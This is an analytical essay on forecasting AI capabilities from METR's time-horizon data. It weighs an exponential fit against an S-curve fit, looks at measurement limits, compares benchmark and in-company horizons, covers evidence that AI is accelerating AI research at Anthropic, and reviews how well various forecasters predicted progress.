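METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The line, with a doubling time of seven months, accounted for 98% of the variation. METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about 167 hours, so a horizon of one hour in early 2025 would need 7.4 doublings to reach it, which would take a little over four years at that rate.

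### The rival fit

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* uses the 15 models that METR considered the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A logistic curve fitted to these models' time horizons, in minutes, has its inflection point on June 6, 2025.

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR estimated task lengths of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, the leading models released just before and just after that curve's inflection date. Doubling those figures puts the ceiling somewhere between three and four hours.

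Ge and colleagues also propose an explanation. They think the ability of base language models grew exponentially as developers added data and computing power, then began to level off because scaling became too expensive. Training models to reason step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, kept overall progress going. Their two-part model is

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

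where base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. This is a small case of the earlier theorem about multiplying S-curves. The fitted inflection points are November 21, 2024, for base ability and June 6, 2026, for reasoning. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless someone makes another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

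### Minutes or logarithms

Ge and colleagues disagreed with METR partly because the two groups measured errors differently. METR's line minimizes squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the single S-curve minimizes squared errors in minutes. The table compares two made-up curves with three made-up measurements.

| Measured horizon | Curve P | Curve Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 minutes | 0.12 | 2 |
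| 5 minutes | 6 | 8 |
| 100 minutes | 120 | 102 |
| Sum of squared errors, in minutes | 401 | 17 |
| Sum of squared errors, in doublings | 0.2 | 19 |

Curve P is always 20% too high. Curve Q is nearly right about the longest horizon but 20 times too high for the shortest. P looks far better if errors are measured in logarithms, but Q looks far better if they are measured in minutes, because an error of two minutes then hardly counts, even when the true value is six seconds.

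Fitting the curve in minutes therefore means fitting the last few models and mostly ignoring the rest. A logistic curve refit with the same inflection point gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute in March 2023, whereas METR estimates about five minutes. Being wrong there by a factor of more than ten adds very little to the curve's squared error.

Logarithms suit these data better than minutes do. Least squares works best when every measurement is about equally noisy, and the noise in METR's measurements is roughly proportional to their size, which makes it about equal on a log scale. METR's 95% interval was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5. Each limit was about a factor of two from the estimate, but in minutes GPT-5's interval was 27 times as wide.

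Ge and colleagues report that the single S-curve had the smallest errors.

| Curve | Typical error |
| --- | --- |
| Single S-curve | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 54 minutes |

These are square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper. The difference between 5 and 18 minutes is small compared with the uncertainty in the data, since METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes. The last row also shows that the comparison is unfair. METR's exponential is the two-part exponential model with the reasoning term set to zero, so the two-part model should fit at least as well. It does worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the success or failure of individual attempts and then scored it in minutes.

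They acknowledge this problem and several others. They tested every curve on the data used to fit it, their two-part model has more adjustable parameters than METR's line, and it leaves out many possible causes of progress. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show that forecasts of it are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They also ask others to check which curves predict new data best.

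### The next models

The new data came quickly. The table starts with the last model in the S-curve fit.

| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19, 2025 | 2.9 hours | 1.4 to 6.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 19, 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new task set | January 29, 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
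| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 20, 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 8, 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.5 on the new tasks come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), those for Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and those for Mythos from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

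Ge and colleagues dated their paper February 9, 2026. METR's best estimate for Opus 4.5 was already above their curve's ceiling, but the interval was wide enough that the ceiling could still have been right. Eleven days later METR added Opus 4.6, whose whole interval lies above four hours. The ceiling is still too low after allowing for METR's change of task set. That change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, the largest increase for any model METR re-estimated, and a ceiling 55% higher would still be below the bottom of the interval for Mythos.

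The evidence against the two-part model is weaker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. If horizons doubled every seven months from there, they would reach five to six hours in July 2026, and the two-part model gives about the same figure. In that model, reasoning would then be halfway up its S-curve and base ability close to its limit, so the overall ceiling is probably at most twice as high, around 11 hours. The estimate for Mythos is above 11 hours, but its interval extends below that.

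METR's original exponential was also far too low. A seven-month doubling time would have put the horizon at about three and a half hours by March 2026, when METR tested Mythos. The single S-curve was leveling off at roughly the same length. Mythos's horizon was more than four times as long as either forecast, so the new measurements refuted the plateau without supporting the seven-month rate. Horizons had doubled about four times in 13 months, or once every three to three and a half months.

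Even people who expected fast progress were surprised. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra considered this much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached half that length.

None of this rules out a later ceiling. A logistic curve's growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling the curve has reached. If the ceiling is 160 hours, growth at 16 hours is only 10% slower than it was at the start, and that change is far too small to detect with intervals this wide. If the horizon initially doubled every three and a half months, the curve would pass its inflection point 11 months after reaching 16 hours.

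*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimated that horizons had been growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, would account for a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. Developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets while its share is small, but only about as fast as those budgets once its share is large. This is a better argument for a slowdown than a fitted ceiling because it rests on a limit that anyone can check.

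### Why the chart stopped in May

METR added no more models for six months after Mythos because it had run out of tasks that were hard enough, not because progress had stopped. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already said that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, and that it needed longer ones.

An AI's time horizon is the task length at which it fails about half the time. If the AI solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve reaches 50% near or beyond the edge of the data, where small changes in the results change the estimate a lot. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours for Opus 4.6 is an extrapolation. METR's January update had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but people had completed only five of these under timed conditions, and the times for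 the other 26 were estimates.

This also made it hard to tell how fast horizons were growing. In April 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that the recent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact, because nobody could put a firm upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do.

METR released an updated chart on November 20, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but AI did worse at tasks that require judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster could reasonably treat judgment as a separate trend, which might be slower or have started later and still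 has very few measurements.

### Does an hour always mean the same thing?

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, which could make steady progress look like a slowdown after 30 minutes. But later models passed 30 minutes and kept gaining at least as fast, so the flat range can't explain the growth from 1 hour to 16 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly from which tasks it solved, without assuming that longer tasks are harder by any fixed amount. After rescaling to fit on the same chart, their scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. The two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models and differed mostly for models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

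This supports the chart as a record of growing ability on METR's tasks. It gives less support to forecasts, because nobody knows how difficulty increases for tasks longer than a day. Horizons could jump without much improvement in the models if 100-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than 30-hour ones, or stall while the models keep improving if the longer tasks are much harder.

Errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons much more than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people completed. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could more than double or halve them, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Correcting every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic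 chart up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

### Horizons inside companies

Ramez Naam's comparison with company data is a more serious challenge because it concerns the work that AI developers do. Naam calculates that METR-style extrapolations put the best AI's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes.

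Naam responds to three objections from critics. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, may not be the best basis for estimating METR-style horizons. This objection has some merit, because METR had no reliable measurements above 16 hours to check the conversion against. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. That could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best AI from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41 that Naam gets when he compares the same models.

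Critics also point out that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, which could greatly shorten an AI's 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, perhaps because the instructions leave out something essential. An AI then has to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the curve used earlier, its 80% horizon would be about a fifth as long as it would be without the impossible tasks. If more than 20% were impossible, no AI could have an 80% horizon.

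METR's own caveats also explain some of the gap. It has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work.

All of these explanations concern the level of the horizon, so they don't explain why OpenAI's internal horizon grew so slowly between June and October. A constant share of impossible tasks, for example, would shorten every model's horizon by the same factor without changing the growth rate. If the slow growth continues for another year, forecasters will have good evidence that time horizons on benchmarks and at work are two different trends.

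### An ending by acceleration

The best evidence of a recent change in the pace of AI progress is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Between August and October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but only for well-specified tasks, and it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

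Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

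Lorica (2026) says in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't fully check this guess because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

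A single jump could look much like a lasting acceleration. A year at 1.9 times the old rate produces about 23 months of ordinary progress, and so does a year at the old rate plus one jump worth 11 months. After a jump, growth would return to its old rate, and a forecast that extrapolated the faster rate would soon be far too high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continued the faster trend. Those models do make a single jump less likely, but they cover only a few months.

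There is less reason to expect a similar speed-up at OpenAI, because its internal horizon grew slowly from June to October. But four months is a short time, and that horizon covers messier work than the benchmarks METR used for Anthropic.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) had already found an acceleration across the industry. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested each curve on data not used to fit it. This is a fairer test than the one in the S-curve paper, which used the same data for fitting and scoring. Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated, and Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models. Ge and colleagues identified the same cause but expected its effect to fade by mid-2026.

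Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their predictions sharply because of METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they estimate from the study that AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI.

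Their estimate is close to 2^0.8, or 1.74, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. If we start from the 1.4 that METR found across all developers' models, the same calculation gives 1.3. Much of the alarm therefore depends on whether Anthropic's faster pace is real and whether other developers will match it. Lifland and colleagues have other evidence. Their simpler methods, such as extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI helps them, give dates from 2027 to mid-2028, but several of these methods also rely on what Anthropic says about itself.

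Cotra (2026), who did not work on the study, goes further than it does by concluding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably already reached "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's safety policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. If she is right, the old trend ended in about October 2025.

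### Which forecasters did best

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

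| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
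| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasts about mathematics were the least accurate. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

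Todd blames his early errors partly on his choice of reference class. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older, slower rate, so many of his forecasts were about halfway between the two. That was a sensible way to allow for regression to the mean, and it would often have worked for countries or chemical prices. He also underestimated how quickly a benchmark score can rise from a low start. A score that doubles at regular intervals takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so it can seem stuck for years and then approach 100% within a few doublings.

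Nearly all of these forecasts depended on whether the post-2024 trend would continue, so the misses are closer to one shared mistake than to many separate ones, and they don't show that cautious forecasters are generally wrong. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same comparison would have favored the superforecasters. Forecasts about the wider economy held up better. Todd and most others expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there haven't been any. His forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may even turn out to be too high.
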